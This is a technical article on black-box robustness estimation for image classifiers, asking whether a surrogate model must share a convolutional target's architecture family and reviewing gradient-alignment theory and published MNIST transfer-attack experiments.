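# Does a surrogate model need the same architecture family as its target when black-box robustness is estimated?

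## What a surrogate-based robustness estimate measures

A surrogate-based robustness estimate measures how well an image classifier holds up against deliberately altered images when the analyst cannot see inside it. The analyst attacks a stand-in model, then counts how many of the resulting images the real classifier gets wrong. Security researchers developed the method to attack models hosted on other people's servers. An auditor can use the same steps to check a model bought from a third party, a use that the survey *Inspect, Understand, Overcome* (2021) mentions for black-box models in general. The result depends on which stand-in the analyst chooses, so it matters whether a convolutional network, long the standard design for image work, needs a stand-in that is also convolutional.

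### Classifiers, adversarial images and budgets

An image classifier takes an array of pixel values, computes a score for each class on a fixed list, and outputs the class with the highest score. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to reduce a loss, which measures how far the predictions are from the correct labels. An adversarial example is an image that someone has changed slightly so that the classifier mislabels it while a person still sees the same thing. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (Papernot, Jha and colleagues, 2016) shows two pictures of a stop sign that look alike to a human, but a classifier labels the altered one a yield sign.

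The perturbation budget, written ε, is the largest change that the test allows. It must be stated with a norm, the rule for measuring the size of a change. In the ℓ∞ norm, the size is the largest shift in any single pixel value, so a budget of 8/255 lets every value in an ordinary 8-bit image move by up to 8 of its 255 steps. In the ℓ2 norm, the size is the square root of the sum of the squared shifts, which permits a large change to a few pixels or a small change to many. Moving each of the 3,072 values in a 32-by-32 colour image by 8/255 gives an ℓ2 length of about 1.74, so budgets in different norms cannot be compared directly. Papers also use different units, so ε = 8 in one and ε = 0.031 in another can be the same budget.

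Most attacks follow the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, which gives, for each pixel value, the direction that makes the classifier's error worse. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step of full size:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x, y))$$

where x is the image, y its correct label and L the loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of size α and recomputes the gradient after each one:

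$$x_{t+1} = \Pi\big(x_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x_t, y))\big)$$

The projection Π moves the image back inside the budget whenever a step takes it outside. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) describes PGD as arguably the most widely used attack of its kind. FGSM is fast but weak, and *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) advises against relying on it alone.

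Both formulas need a gradient, and computing it requires the model's weights, which an analyst has only with white-box access. With black-box access, the analyst can only submit images and read the model's outputs, sometimes no more than the top label. *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* (Cox and Bunzel, 2025) divides black-box attacks into two types. Query-based attacks repeatedly query the model and refine the image based on its outputs. According to Carlini and colleagues, this could take more than 100,000 queries in 2019. Transfer-based attacks compute the gradient on another model and rely on the altered image also fooling the model under test. The model under test is called the target model, and the model that the analyst controls and attacks in its place is called the surrogate model, or "substitute" in older papers.

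### What the models compute

A convolutional network slides small filters across the image. Each filter computes the same weighted sum at every position, so it responds to a local pattern, such as an edge, wherever the pattern occurs. Later layers filter the outputs of earlier ones, and the last layers turn the result into class scores. In *Careful What You Wish For*, Khaled, Nicolescu and Gohring de Magalhães (2022) define a convolutional network as having at least one layer that applies filters this way.

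A fully connected network, or multilayer perceptron, takes the image as one long list of numbers, and its design doesn't encode which pixels are neighbours. Each unit computes its own weighted sum of all the values in the previous layer and applies a nonlinear function to the sum. Without hidden layers, the network is logistic regression, which computes one weighted sum of the pixels per class and uses a fixed formula to turn the sums into probabilities. In logistic regression, a given change to one pixel changes a class's sum by the same amount whatever the rest of the image contains.

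A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches and represents each patch as a vector. Its attention layers update each vector with a weighted mixture of information from all the others, using weights computed from the image. Distant parts of the image can therefore influence each other from the first layer, which a small filter does not allow.

An architecture family is a broad class of model design. A surrogate is matched if it comes from the target's family and cross-family if it comes from another.

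### From surrogate to estimate

The procedure has four steps:

1. Obtain a surrogate, by downloading a model for the same task or by training one.
2. Perturb a set of test images, within a stated budget, so that the surrogate gets them wrong.
3. Run the perturbed images through the target.
4. Count the target's errors.

When the analyst trains the surrogate, the target usually supplies the labels. Papernot and colleagues started with a small set of representative images, chose an architecture (they advised a convolutional network for image tasks), and trained the surrogate on the target's labels for those images. They then generated new images by shifting the old ones in directions in which the surrogate's output was changing, had the target label these too, and repeated the cycle. A recent variant, *Contract And Conquer* (2026), trains the surrogate on the target's outputs for the one image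 under attack and for the images closest to it in a randomly drawn pool, then attacks that surrogate with full access.

Surrogate-based robustness estimates rely on an assumption stated in *A Formalization of Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (Dreossi, Ghosh et al., 2019): if the surrogate captures the target accurately, an input that fools the surrogate should fool the target. Whether this holds depends on what "accurately" means. Two models can have high label agreement, meaning that they predict the same class on most inputs, and still respond differently to small changes around those inputs. Gradient alignment, the cosine of the angle between the two models' loss gradients, describes how similarly they respond to such changes.

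The choice of surrogate can greatly affect the estimate. In an invented example, a convolutional target classifies 1,000 test images correctly. The analyst fixes a norm and a perturbation budget and, for comparison, can also attack the target directly.

| Model on which the attack runs | Images the target then gets wrong | Estimated robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The target itself (white-box) | 800 | 20% |
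| Convolutional surrogate | 500 | 50% |
| Logistic regression surrogate | 100 | 90% |

The target is the same in every row. The last two rows give transfer accuracy, which is the target's accuracy on images made using a surrogate. The transfer rate is the share of those images that the target gets wrong. It is 50% for the convolutional surrogate and 10% for logistic regression.

Percentages like these depend on what the analyst divides by, so comparing two transfer rates requires knowing both denominators. Carlini and colleagues note that papers differ on whether the target must have classified the original image correctly. Suppose the 1,000 images came from a test set of 1,250, and the target misclassified the other 250 before any attack. Counting those as errors lowers 20%, 50% and 90% to 16%, 40% and 72%. Another convention is to count only the images that fooled the surrogate. If the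 logistic regression attack fooled logistic regression itself on only 400 images, and those include all 100 of the target's errors, the transfer rate becomes 25% instead of 10%.

### Why a poor surrogate makes the target look safer

Worst-case robust accuracy is the share of inputs that the target classifies correctly under every perturbation within the budget. *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness* (2019) defines it, equivalently, as the lowest accuracy the classifier can reach at a given ε. For n images, write f for the target and δ for a perturbation. The worst-case robust accuracy R and the transfer accuracy T of a surrogate S are then

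$$R(\varepsilon) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \min_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} \mathbf{1}[f(x_i + \delta) = y_i], \qquad T_S(\varepsilon) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[f(x_i + \delta_i^S) = y_i]$$

The bracketed term is 1 if the target is right and 0 if it is wrong, and δᵢˢ is the perturbation that the attack on S produced for image i. R takes the minimum over all perturbations within the budget, including δᵢˢ, so the minimum cannot exceed the value at δᵢˢ. Hence R(ε) ≤ T_S(ε), both for each image and on average.

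The argument holds for any surrogate, including a perfect copy of the target, logistic regression and random noise, provided that the images, norm and budget are the same for both quantities. The two quantities are equal only if the surrogate's image fools the target whenever some allowed image would. Sampling error adds about three percentage points of uncertainty either way for an estimate of 50% on 1,000 test images, which is too little to explain a difference between 50% and 90%.

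White-box results are also upper bounds on robust accuracy. The direct attack in the example found 800 failures, so the target's worst-case robust accuracy is at most 20%, and a better attack might find 850, which would lower that bound. As *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) points out, an attack that fails to find an adversarial example within ε does not guarantee that none exists. The overestimate can be very large. In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018), Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues used gradient-free attacks to reduce the accuracy of several recently proposed defences to near zero.

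A transfer attack can occasionally beat a direct one, because a direct attack may not find the worst-case perturbation. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) trained a convolutional network to resist attack on MNIST, a collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. At an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3, the network kept 95.6% accuracy under direct FGSM and 95.4% under FGSM images made on a different convolutional network. Worst-case accuracy is still no higher than accuracy under the transfer attack, since 100-step PGD from 20 random starting points lowered the same network's accuracy to 89.3%. When a transfer attack beats a strong direct attack by a wide margin, Carlini and colleagues suspect gradient masking, where the target's own gradients mislead the attack even though adversarial examples still exist.

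Since every surrogate gives an upper bound on robustness, an analyst with several can keep the lowest result for each image. *New CleverHans Feature* (Goodfellow, 2018) recommends this for lists of attacks, and the same reasoning applies to a surrogate panel, a set of different surrogates that yields one joint estimate. If 30 of the 100 images whose attacks succeeded from logistic regression were not among the convolutional surrogate's 500, the panel's count is 530 and the estimate falls from 50% to 47%. Adding a bad surrogate to a panel cannot raise the estimate, but using one alone can greatly overstate robustness.

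### Three quantities that go by the name of robustness

Worst-case robustness is a property of the target alone. It does not depend on who is attacking or what they know.

Robustness against an attacker who has only surrogates differs from white-box robustness, and some researchers think it is more useful to measure. Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *PubDef*, call the white-box attacker unrealistic and propose one who can use any publicly available model for the task but can neither train a model nor send the target repeated queries. They report accuracy under the strongest pairing from 24 public models and 11 attack methods. On ImageNet, a large benchmark of photographs, their defended classifier was 62% accurate under these attacks, compared with 36% for the best earlier defence. The accuracy of an undefended classifier fell from 80% on clean images to 0%. Carlini and colleagues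 argue instead that a defence has to hold against an attacker who knows how it works, because secrecy about the design seldom lasts.

An analyst without white-box access does not need to settle that dispute, but does have to say what the number measures. The 90% in the example is a very loose upper bound on worst-case robustness. It is exactly right for an attacker who has only logistic regression, though few attackers are so restricted. The choice of surrogate also depends on what is being measured. A worst-case estimate requires whichever surrogate gives the lowest number, regardless of its family, while an estimate for a particular kind of attacker requires the models that attacker would plausibly have.

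The third quantity is the surrogate's own robustness. The analyst attacks the surrogate, records how often it fails, and reports that rate as the target's, without testing the target on any perturbed image. Neither model's failure rate bounds the other's, so the estimate can be too high or too low. For example, an MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues trained in the ordinary way fell from 99.2% accuracy to 6.4% under FGSM. With adversarial training, in which the model learns from attacked images, the same architecture kept 95.6% under the same attack at the same budget. Using the ordinary network as a proxy for the adversarially trained one would have understated its accuracy under that attack by 89 points, and the reverse substitution would have overstated accuracy by as much.

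A surrogate trained on the target's answers may inherit some of the target's robustness. Khaled and colleagues found that copies of adversarially trained models were more accurate on adversarial images than copies of ordinary models. But they tested the copies on images crafted against the original, which is an easier test than attacking the copy directly, and even if copies tend to inherit robustness, the amount may vary. A surrogate's own robustness score is also a weak guide to how well its adversarial images will work against the target. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) ranked 68 defended models for CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs, by their robustness to direct attack. Across nine attacks, a model's place in that ranking was not a significant factor in how well its adversarial images transferred to other defended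 models.

### Same family, same architecture, same training

"The same kind of model" can mean several things. Two convolutional networks belong to the same family even if one has ten times as many layers. They share an exact architecture only if their layers match in type, number, order and size. Models can also follow the same general plan but differ in size, as when a designer widens every layer. Models with the same architecture can still differ in training, which includes the data, the labels, the random starting weights, and whether the model saw attacked images. Researchers use these terms loosely. For example, Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) count DenseNet, EfficientNet and MobileNet as separate families in *Defense That Attacks*, though all three are convolutional.

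Mądry and colleagues attacked an adversarially trained convolutional network on CIFAR-10, both directly and through two surrogates with the same architecture. The target had 87.3% accuracy on clean images and 50.0% under direct seven-step PGD at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. Images transferred from the same attack on an independently trained surrogate, which had also been adversarially trained, left the target with 64.2% accuracy. Images from a surrogate with ordinary training left it with 86.0%, barely below the clean figure. This is one target on one dataset, from 2017, but it shows that a matched architecture does not guarantee a tight estimate.

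At the other extreme, a surrogate that reproduces the target's function exactly is as good as the target. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (2019) reports copies that matched the original up to rounding error, and every adversarial example made on them transferred. Real surrogates fall between these cases, and Cox and Bunzel argue that trying every possible surrogate is computationally infeasible.

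Any surrogate gives a valid upper bound on worst-case robust accuracy, so whether a convolutional target needs a convolutional surrogate depends on how much looser the bound becomes with a surrogate from another family. An experiment can measure this by changing only the surrogate's family, from convolutional to fully connected, logistic regression or vision transformer. The target, test images, norm, budget and attack stay fixed, and every surrogate gets the same training data and style of training. The question is then how far transfer accuracy rises and whether the rise depends on ε.

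## Why the surrogate's family changes the estimate in theory

For small perturbations, how much a surrogate loosens the bound depends mainly on how closely its gradients align with the target's. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2019) derived this result in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* from a linear approximation of the target's loss. Their formula doesn't include the surrogate's architecture, so changing the family can affect the estimate only by changing the surrogate's gradients.

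### The first-order result

Let g be the gradient of the target's loss at an image x, and ĝ the gradient of the surrogate's loss at the same image. For a small perturbation δ, the target's loss is roughly

$$L(x+\delta) \approx L(x) + g^\top \delta$$

where the last term multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the products. The analyst can't compute g and so chooses the δ that most increases the surrogate's loss. Under an ℓ2 budget, that is a step of length ε along ĝ. Substituting this step into the target's loss gives an increase of

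$$\Delta L \approx \varepsilon\,\frac{g^\top \hat g}{\|\hat g\|_2} = \varepsilon\,\|g\|_2\, a, \qquad a = \frac{g^\top \hat g}{\|g\|_2\,\|\hat g\|_2}$$

Here a is the gradient alignment. A direct attack on the target has a = 1 and raises the loss by ε‖g‖₂, the largest first-order increase possible for a perturbation of that length. The surrogate's attack produces a fraction a of that increase. The derivation covers binary classifiers and ignores the limits on pixel values.

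Since ε and a enter the formula only as a product, lowering the alignment has the same effect as shrinking the budget. An attack through a surrogate with alignment 0.5 tests the target at about half the nominal ε. Suppose the target's score is positive when it picks the correct class, and that for some image the score is 1.2 and falls by 2 per unit of distance along the steepest direction. A direct attack needs a budget of 0.6 to bring the score to zero, and an attack through this surrogate needs 1.2.

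If the alignment were the same for every image, the target's transfer accuracy at ε would equal its accuracy under direct attack at aε. The figures below are invented and use a = 0.5.

| ε | Accuracy under direct attack | Transfer accuracy | Overestimate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 92% | 12 |
| 2 | 50% | 80% | 30 |
| 4 | 20% | 50% | 30 |
| 8 | 2% | 20% | 18 |
| 16 | 0% | 2% | 2 |

The overestimate is small at very small budgets, where neither attack has much effect, and at very large ones, where both succeed. A study that tests only one budget can therefore find a large family effect or almost none, depending on the budget.

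Alignment varies between images, so the average can be misleading. If half the images have alignment 1 and the other half have alignment 0, the mean is 0.5, but to first order the attack fails on the second half at every budget. A negative alignment makes the target more confident in the correct class. A random direction in the 784 dimensions of an MNIST image typically has a cosine of about 0.04 with any given gradient, positive or negative, so even an alignment of 0.2 carries information about the target.

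Under an ℓ∞ budget, the best step on the surrogate is the FGSM step, ε · sign(ĝ). The fraction of the direct attack's effect that survives is then

$$a_\infty = \frac{\sum_i g_i\,\mathrm{sign}(\hat g_i)}{\sum_i |g_i|} = 2p - 1$$

where p is the share of the target's total absolute gradient that falls on pixel values where the two signs agree. Agreement on 75% of that total halves the effective budget, and agreement on 50% leaves nothing. The size of the surrogate's gradient at each pixel drops out, so a surrogate can misjudge how much each pixel matters and still produce a strong ℓ∞ attack, provided that it gets the signs right where the target is sensitive.

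### Gradient size and loss variability

Demontis and colleagues identify two further factors. The first is the size of the target's gradient, measured as ‖g‖₂ for an ℓ2 budget and as the sum of its entries' absolute values for an ℓ∞ budget. It is the same for every surrogate, so it can't explain why one surrogate gives a lower estimate than another, but it does affect the budget at which attacks begin to work. Strong regularisation, which penalises complexity during training, tends to produce smoother functions with smaller gradients. Gradient sizes are hard to compare between families, though, because doubling all the weights and the offset of a linear classifier doubles the gradient of its score without moving its decision boundary.

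The other factor is the variability of the surrogate's loss. To measure it, an analyst trains the surrogate several times on different samples from the same source and computes the variance of its loss at a fixed image:

$$V = \mathbb{E}[\hat L^2] - \mathbb{E}[\hat L]^2$$

When V is high, much of the surrogate's loss surface depends on the particular sample it was trained on. An attack that climbs this surface may stop at a local maximum that the target doesn't have. V isn't in the first-order formula, which uses only the gradient at the original image, but it matters once an attack takes several steps. For this reason, Demontis and colleagues recommend strongly regularised surrogates.

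A surrogate's regularisation can matter more than its architecture family. One target in the study was a regularised fully connected network that separates 8s from 9s in MNIST. A surrogate with the same design and regularisation, trained on different images, had a mean alignment of 0.80 with the target. A strongly regularised linear support vector machine (SVM), a linear classifier trained to leave a wide gap between the classes, reached 0.79. An unregularised network of the same design reached 0.68, and a weakly regularised linear SVM reached only 0.32.

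### What each family does to the gradient

For logistic regression, write w_k for the pixel weights of class k, which act as a fixed template, and p_k for the probability that the model assigns to that class. The gradient of the usual loss for an image of class y is

$$\hat g = \sum_k \big(p_k - \mathbf{1}[k = y]\big)\, w_k$$

Only the templates' coefficients in the gradient depend on the image. They sum to zero, so with ten classes every gradient lies in a space of at most nine dimensions. With two classes, the gradients for all images of a class point in the same direction, and an ℓ∞ attack adds the same pattern to each image. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) demonstrated this in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* with a logistic regression that distinguishes 3s from 7s. FGSM finds the exact worst-case ℓ∞ perturbation for such a model, and at ε = 0.25 it raised the error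 rate from 1.6% to 99%.

A fixed direction works less well against a target whose gradient changes from image to image. The highest mean alignment that a single direction can have with the target's gradients on one class is the length of their average, after each gradient is scaled to length 1. If half the images have one gradient direction and the rest have a direction perpendicular to it, this limit is 0.71. With ten mutually perpendicular directions in equal shares, it is 0.32. A two-class logistic regression surrogate has only one gradient direction per class, so it can't exceed this limit however well it is trained.

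In a fully connected network, the templates change with the image. Many networks use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged. Around a given image, some units are on and the others are off, and the network computes a linear function whose template depends on which units are on. A different image switches on different units. The fully connected design doesn't relate a pixel's gradient to its neighbours' gradients.

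Convolution does impose such a relation. Backpropagation computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, and its last step adds up copies of the first-layer filters, one copy of each filter for each position, scaled by how much the loss depends on the filter's output there. The gradient is therefore a sum of small overlapping patterns, which recur across the image because every position uses the same filters.

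A vision transformer also reuses weights, since one linear map encodes every patch. But its patches usually don't overlap, so the gradient can change abruptly at their borders. Attention lets the gradient in one patch depend on the content of distant patches.

These differences make it plausible that convolutional networks align better with each other than with transformers or linear models, but they don't determine by how much, because training also shapes the weights and two designs can learn similar functions. The evidence that gradient similarity explains transfer comes from simple settings. *RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) lists ten theories of transfer and the tests behind each. For gradient similarity, it lists tests on MNIST with feed-forward networks and an ℓ2 budget of 1.

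### The argument that all families share vulnerable directions

The surrogate's family matters little if models trained on the same data are vulnerable in the same directions. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that this shared vulnerability could arise because the models are nearly linear. In a linear model with n pixel values and a mean absolute weight of m, an ℓ∞ perturbation of size ε can shift the weighted sum by εmn. With 784 pixels, a mean absolute weight of 0.05 and ε = 0.1, the shift is 3.9, though no pixel changes by more than 0.1. They argued that neural networks are vulnerable in the same way because designers build them from nearly linear parts to make training easier.

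Goodfellow and colleagues also suggested that networks "all resemble the linear classifier learned on the same training set". If this were fully true, logistic regression would be a good surrogate for almost any model trained on that data. To test the idea, they made adversarial images on a maxout network, whose units output the largest of several linear functions, and gave them to a linear softmax classifier, the multi-class form of logistic regression. When both models were wrong, they predicted the same wrong class 84.6% of the time. A radial basis function network, whose response fades with distance from stored points, matched the maxout network's prediction in 54.3% of such cases. Goodfellow and colleagues acknowledged that linearity didn't explain all the shared errors. Their test also measured transfer from the maxout network to the linear model, whereas an analyst with a logistic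 regression surrogate needs transfer in the other direction.

In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) measured how many vulnerable directions two models share. For each MNIST image, they searched for mutually perpendicular perturbations, each with an ℓ2 length of at most 5, that fooled a source model. When both models were fully connected networks, an average of 44 perturbations fooled the source, and about 25 of those also fooled the target. When both were convolutional networks, an average of 15 fooled the source, and only 2.2 of those also fooled the target. Two models from the same family may therefore share few vulnerable directions, at least when measured with this search method.

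The same work shows that at most 1/a² mutually perpendicular directions can each have alignment a or more with a given gradient, which allows 4 directions at 0.5 and 25 at 0.2. Two surrogates can therefore each have an alignment of 0.5 with the target and none with each other. If four surrogates have mutually perpendicular gradients, each with an alignment of 0.5, the average of their gradient directions points in the same direction as the target's gradient. This is a geometric argument for combining dissimilar surrogates in a panel.

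Tramèr and colleagues also compared decision boundaries, the surfaces where a model's prediction changes. They took pairs of models from a logistic regression, an SVM and a fully connected network, and measured how far each model's boundary lay from an image in a given direction. For most pairs, the two boundaries were closer to each other than the image was to either. An attack that goes somewhat past the surrogate's boundary should then cross the target's as well. The gaps between boundaries were much larger for attacks made on the SVM, and the researchers attributed this to how their SVM handled multiple classes.

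Their theoretical explanation starts from a perturbation that needs no surrogate. It moves an image along the straight line between the average image of its own class and that of the other class. They proved that this can fool any model that meets two conditions. The model's last layer has to rely on the difference between the class averages of the features it receives, and the earlier layers have to carry the shift in pixels over to roughly that same difference. They tested four kinds of model on 3s and 7s, with shifts of ℓ2 length 4:

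| Model | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy on shifted images | Earlier layers preserve the shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 98.2% | 39% | Yes |
| Quadratic | 99.3% | 51% | Yes |
| Fully connected | 99.3% | 43% | Yes |
| Convolutional | 99.9% | 76% | No |

The convolutional network was the only one that failed the second condition, and it lost the least accuracy. It still misclassified 24% of the shifted images, so it partly shared the weakness. This is a reason to be cautious about using linear surrogates for convolutional targets, because linear models pick up directions like the shift between class averages.

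### Models that don't share directions

Tramèr and colleagues also built a case in which transfer fails completely. They began with a linear model and a quadratic one, whose score includes products of pairs of pixels. Both separated 3s from 7s with over 98% accuracy, and adversarial images transferred between them more than 60% of the time. They then altered two central pixels in every image to have opposite signs in 3s and the same sign in 7s, so that the product of the two pixels identified the digit perfectly. The quadratic model can use this product, which a linear model can't represent.

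Both models remained easy to fool after retraining, but with different perturbations. Ordinary gradient perturbations fooled the linear model, while changing the signs of the two central pixels fooled the quadratic model. Neither perturbation transferred to the other model. The models had the same inputs and labels, so shared training data doesn't guarantee that their gradients align. The dataset is artificial, and Tramèr and colleagues left open whether any natural dataset behaves this way.

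Charles, Rosenberg and Papailiopoulos (2018), in *A Geometric Perspective on the Transferability of Adversarial Directions*, proved that linear models do share a direction. Suppose that a dataset has two classes, labelled +1 and −1, which a linear model can separate perfectly. Let w* be the weights of the separator with the widest margin. These weights are a combination of training examples, w* = Σ αᵢyᵢxᵢ, with no negative αᵢ and with Σ αᵢyᵢ = 0. For any other linear separator, with weights w, offset b and margin γ,

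$$w^\top w^* = \sum_i \alpha_i y_i\,(w^\top x_i + b) \ge \gamma \sum_i \alpha_i > 0$$

The two sets of weights always have positive alignment, so a large enough step against w* fools both models, but the proof doesn't limit the size of that step. An alignment of 0.01 would satisfy the proof, yet the step would have to be 100 times as large as in a direct attack. A shared direction can therefore exist even when no step along it within a fixed ε fools both models.

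Charles and colleagues also found an asymmetry between linear models and networks. For a restricted class of two-layer ReLU networks, they constructed a direction that fools every network in the class that fits the data, as well as every linear separator. A direction that fools the linear models may not fool such a network, because the region the network assigns to one class can extend forever in that direction, so moving an image that way never changes its classification. In their MNIST experiments, images made on linear SVMs fooled neural networks only slightly more often than random noise did.

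That result looks hard to reconcile with the alignment of 0.79 that Demontis and colleagues found between a linear SVM and a network. But they used two digits, an ℓ2 budget and strong regularisation, while Charles and colleagues used all ten digits and an ℓ∞ budget. A linear surrogate's alignment seems to depend heavily on such choices, so neither figure is a general value for the family.

### Where the derivation fails

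The first-order formula approximates a curved loss with a straight line, which is accurate only for small perturbations or for functions with little curvature. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that clean images and their FGSM adversarial versions lay in different linear regions, and that networks were more non-linear along the FGSM direction than along a random one. It concluded that this falsifies the assumption behind the linear explanation.

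The first-order approximation may still predict the change in loss well when a line crosses many regions, because the loss along it may bend only slightly at each border. When Tramèr and colleagues added curvature terms to their attack on a smooth fully connected network, the best perturbation stayed almost parallel to the gradient. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) proves that a gradient step produces adversarial examples in fully connected networks with random weights, though trained networks may behave differently. The first-order result is more reliable for predicting which surrogate will do better at a small ε than for predicting the exact accuracy at a large one.

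Pixel limits add another error at large budgets. Most MNIST pixels are close to black or white, and a black pixel can't get darker, so clipping removes part of the planned step. The alignment of the remaining step can be higher or lower than the formula assumes.

With iterated attacks such as PGD, gradient alignment at the original image describes only the first step. Later steps use the surrogate's gradient at already perturbed images, where it may diverge from the target's. If the surrogate is a two-class logistic regression, its gradient direction is the same everywhere, so extra steps gain nothing. If it is a flexible network, extra steps can find a stronger attack or fit the perturbation to quirks of the surrogate that the target lacks.

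The formula also assumes that the attack uses the whole budget. Tramèr and colleagues tried an optimiser that searched for adversarial examples only within the linear region around each image. It succeeded on the source network for 93% of images, but its perturbations transferred only 17% of the time, compared with 95% for a gradient step. For a robustness estimate, the analyst should therefore use the full budget, even after the surrogate's prediction flips.

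Saturation occurs when a model is so confident that its loss is nearly flat. If a two-class logistic model gives the correct class a score of 20, the gradient of its loss is about 500 million times smaller than the gradient of the score. The formula then gives almost no increase in loss, even if a modest perturbation would lower the score enough to change the prediction. Demontis and colleagues avoid this problem by attacking the score instead of the loss.

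When a defence masks the target's gradient but barely moves its decision boundary, a surrogate can supply a better attack direction than the target's own gradient. Tramèr and colleagues attacked an adversarially trained network through an undefended one. Along the attack direction, the undefended network's boundary was on average 1.64 from the image, and the two networks' boundaries were 0.63 apart, compared with 0.32 when the target was also undefended. A perturbation of length 5 was easily long enough to cross both boundaries. The alignment between such a surrogate's gradient and the masked gradient would therefore be a poor guide to how well the surrogate works.

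### What theory predicts for a convolutional target

Within these limits, a surrogate for a convolutional target must be well aligned with it and have a stable loss, but need not be convolutional. Shared filters and locality are reasons to expect better alignment from a convolutional surrogate, but they don't guarantee it, and a smooth model from another family could do better than an unregularised convolutional network. Logistic regression is at a disadvantage when the target's gradients vary widely between images, and this should be most visible at intermediate budgets.

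A researcher who has both models can compute the alignment with one backward pass through each, without running an attack. An analyst can't measure alignment directly on a real black box, as Demontis and colleagues accept. If the target returns precise scores, the analyst can still compare surrogates by moving an image a short distance along each surrogate's normalised gradient and recording the change in the target's loss per unit of distance. This change estimates ‖g‖₂ × a. Although ‖g‖₂ is unknown, it is the same for every surrogate at that image, so the estimates rank the surrogates by alignment unless rounding or saturation hides the change. If the target returns only its top label, a short step usually doesn't change that label, and the analyst has to judge surrogates by how often their adversarial images transfer.

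## Small-image experiments with logistic regression and small networks as surrogates

On MNIST digits, fully connected surrogates fooled a convolutional target about 15 percentage points less often than convolutional surrogates did. Logistic regression surrogates also did worse than a direct attack. Both results come from 2016 experiments with small networks and large perturbation budgets. Two pieces of advice from the same work seem to conflict: to use a convolutional surrogate for images, and not to worry much about the surrogate's architecture.

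### Nine neural surrogates for one convolutional target

Both pieces of advice appear in *Practical Black-Box Attacks*. Papernot and colleagues recommended a convolutional surrogate because convolutional networks suit image tasks, and an attacker usually knows the task even without seeing the model. They didn't base this recommendation on a comparison. They also wrote, based on an experiment with nine architectures, that the type, number and size of the surrogate's layers have "relatively little impact" on the attack's success.

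The researchers trained the target themselves, using two convolutional layers followed by two fully connected layers of 200 units. Each surrogate started from 150 MNIST test images labeled by the target, then went through six rounds of generating new images for the target to label. The adversarial images came from FGSM at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.4, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. The transfer rates below are shares of all the images made on a surrogate, including any that failed to fool that surrogate.

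| Surrogate | Filters in convolutional layers | Units in fully connected layers | Surrogate's accuracy | Transfer rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (same architecture as the target) | 32, 64 | 200, 200 | 82.81% | 75.74% |
| L | 32 | 1000, 200 | 75.43% | 65.95% |
| F | 32, 64 | 200 | 79.19% | 64.28% |
| H | 32 | 200, 200 | 74.67% | 63.44% |
| M | 32 | 200, 200 (sigmoid) | 76.04% | 62.00% |
| G | 32, 64 | none | 78.31% | 61.17% |
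| K | none | 1000, 500, 200 | 70.75% | 54.45% |
| J | none | 1000, 200 | 68.99% | 47.03% |
| I | none | 200, 200, 200 | 71.25% | 43.48% |

The accuracy column gives the share of MNIST test images that each surrogate classified correctly. Papernot and colleagues didn't report how often these nine surrogates gave the same label as the target, but that share would be close to the accuracy if the target was nearly always right.

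Every convolutional surrogate fooled the target more often than any fully connected one. The lowest convolutional transfer rate was 61.17%, and the highest fully connected rate was 54.45%. On average, the five convolutional surrogates that differ from the target fooled it on 63.4% of images, and the three fully connected ones on 48.3%. These averages give robustness estimates of 36.6% and 51.7% accuracy, compared with 24.3% from the surrogate with the target's exact architecture. Switching from the exact architecture to another convolutional one therefore loosens the estimate by 12 points, and switching to a fully connected network loosens it by another 15.

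Some of that gap may come from how well each surrogate learned the task. The convolutional surrogates were 75% to 83% accurate and the fully connected ones 69% to 71%, and across all nine the correlation between accuracy and transfer rate is 0.88. Within each family, however, accuracy is a poor predictor of transfer. Surrogate G was three points more accurate than surrogate L, but its transfer rate was five points lower. Surrogate I was the most accurate fully connected network and had the lowest transfer rate of all.

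Papernot and colleagues saw the same thing on a dataset of 43 kinds of traffic sign, where they trained three convolutional surrogates for a wider convolutional target. One surrogate started from half as many images as the other two and reached only 60% accuracy, compared with 71%, but its adversarial images transferred about as well or better. At a budget of 0.3, the three surrogates' transfer rates ranged from 64% to 69%. Because all the surrogates were convolutional, these results don't show whether architecture family matters.

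The MNIST experiment can't fully separate the effect of the surrogate's architecture family from the effect of its accuracy. This matters less to an analyst with a fixed number of queries than to a theorist, because a family that learns less from the same queries produces a looser robustness estimate whichever effect is responsible.

Differences of a few points in the table may be noise. The paper gives one figure per architecture and does not report the spread over repeated training runs, and training details could change the result a great deal. When Papernot and colleagues generated the training images for surrogate A with steps of 0.3 instead of 0.1, its transfer rate at a budget of 0.25 fell from 22.35% to 10.82%, although its architecture still matched the target's. At a budget of 0.5, the same change lowered the rate by only about three points.

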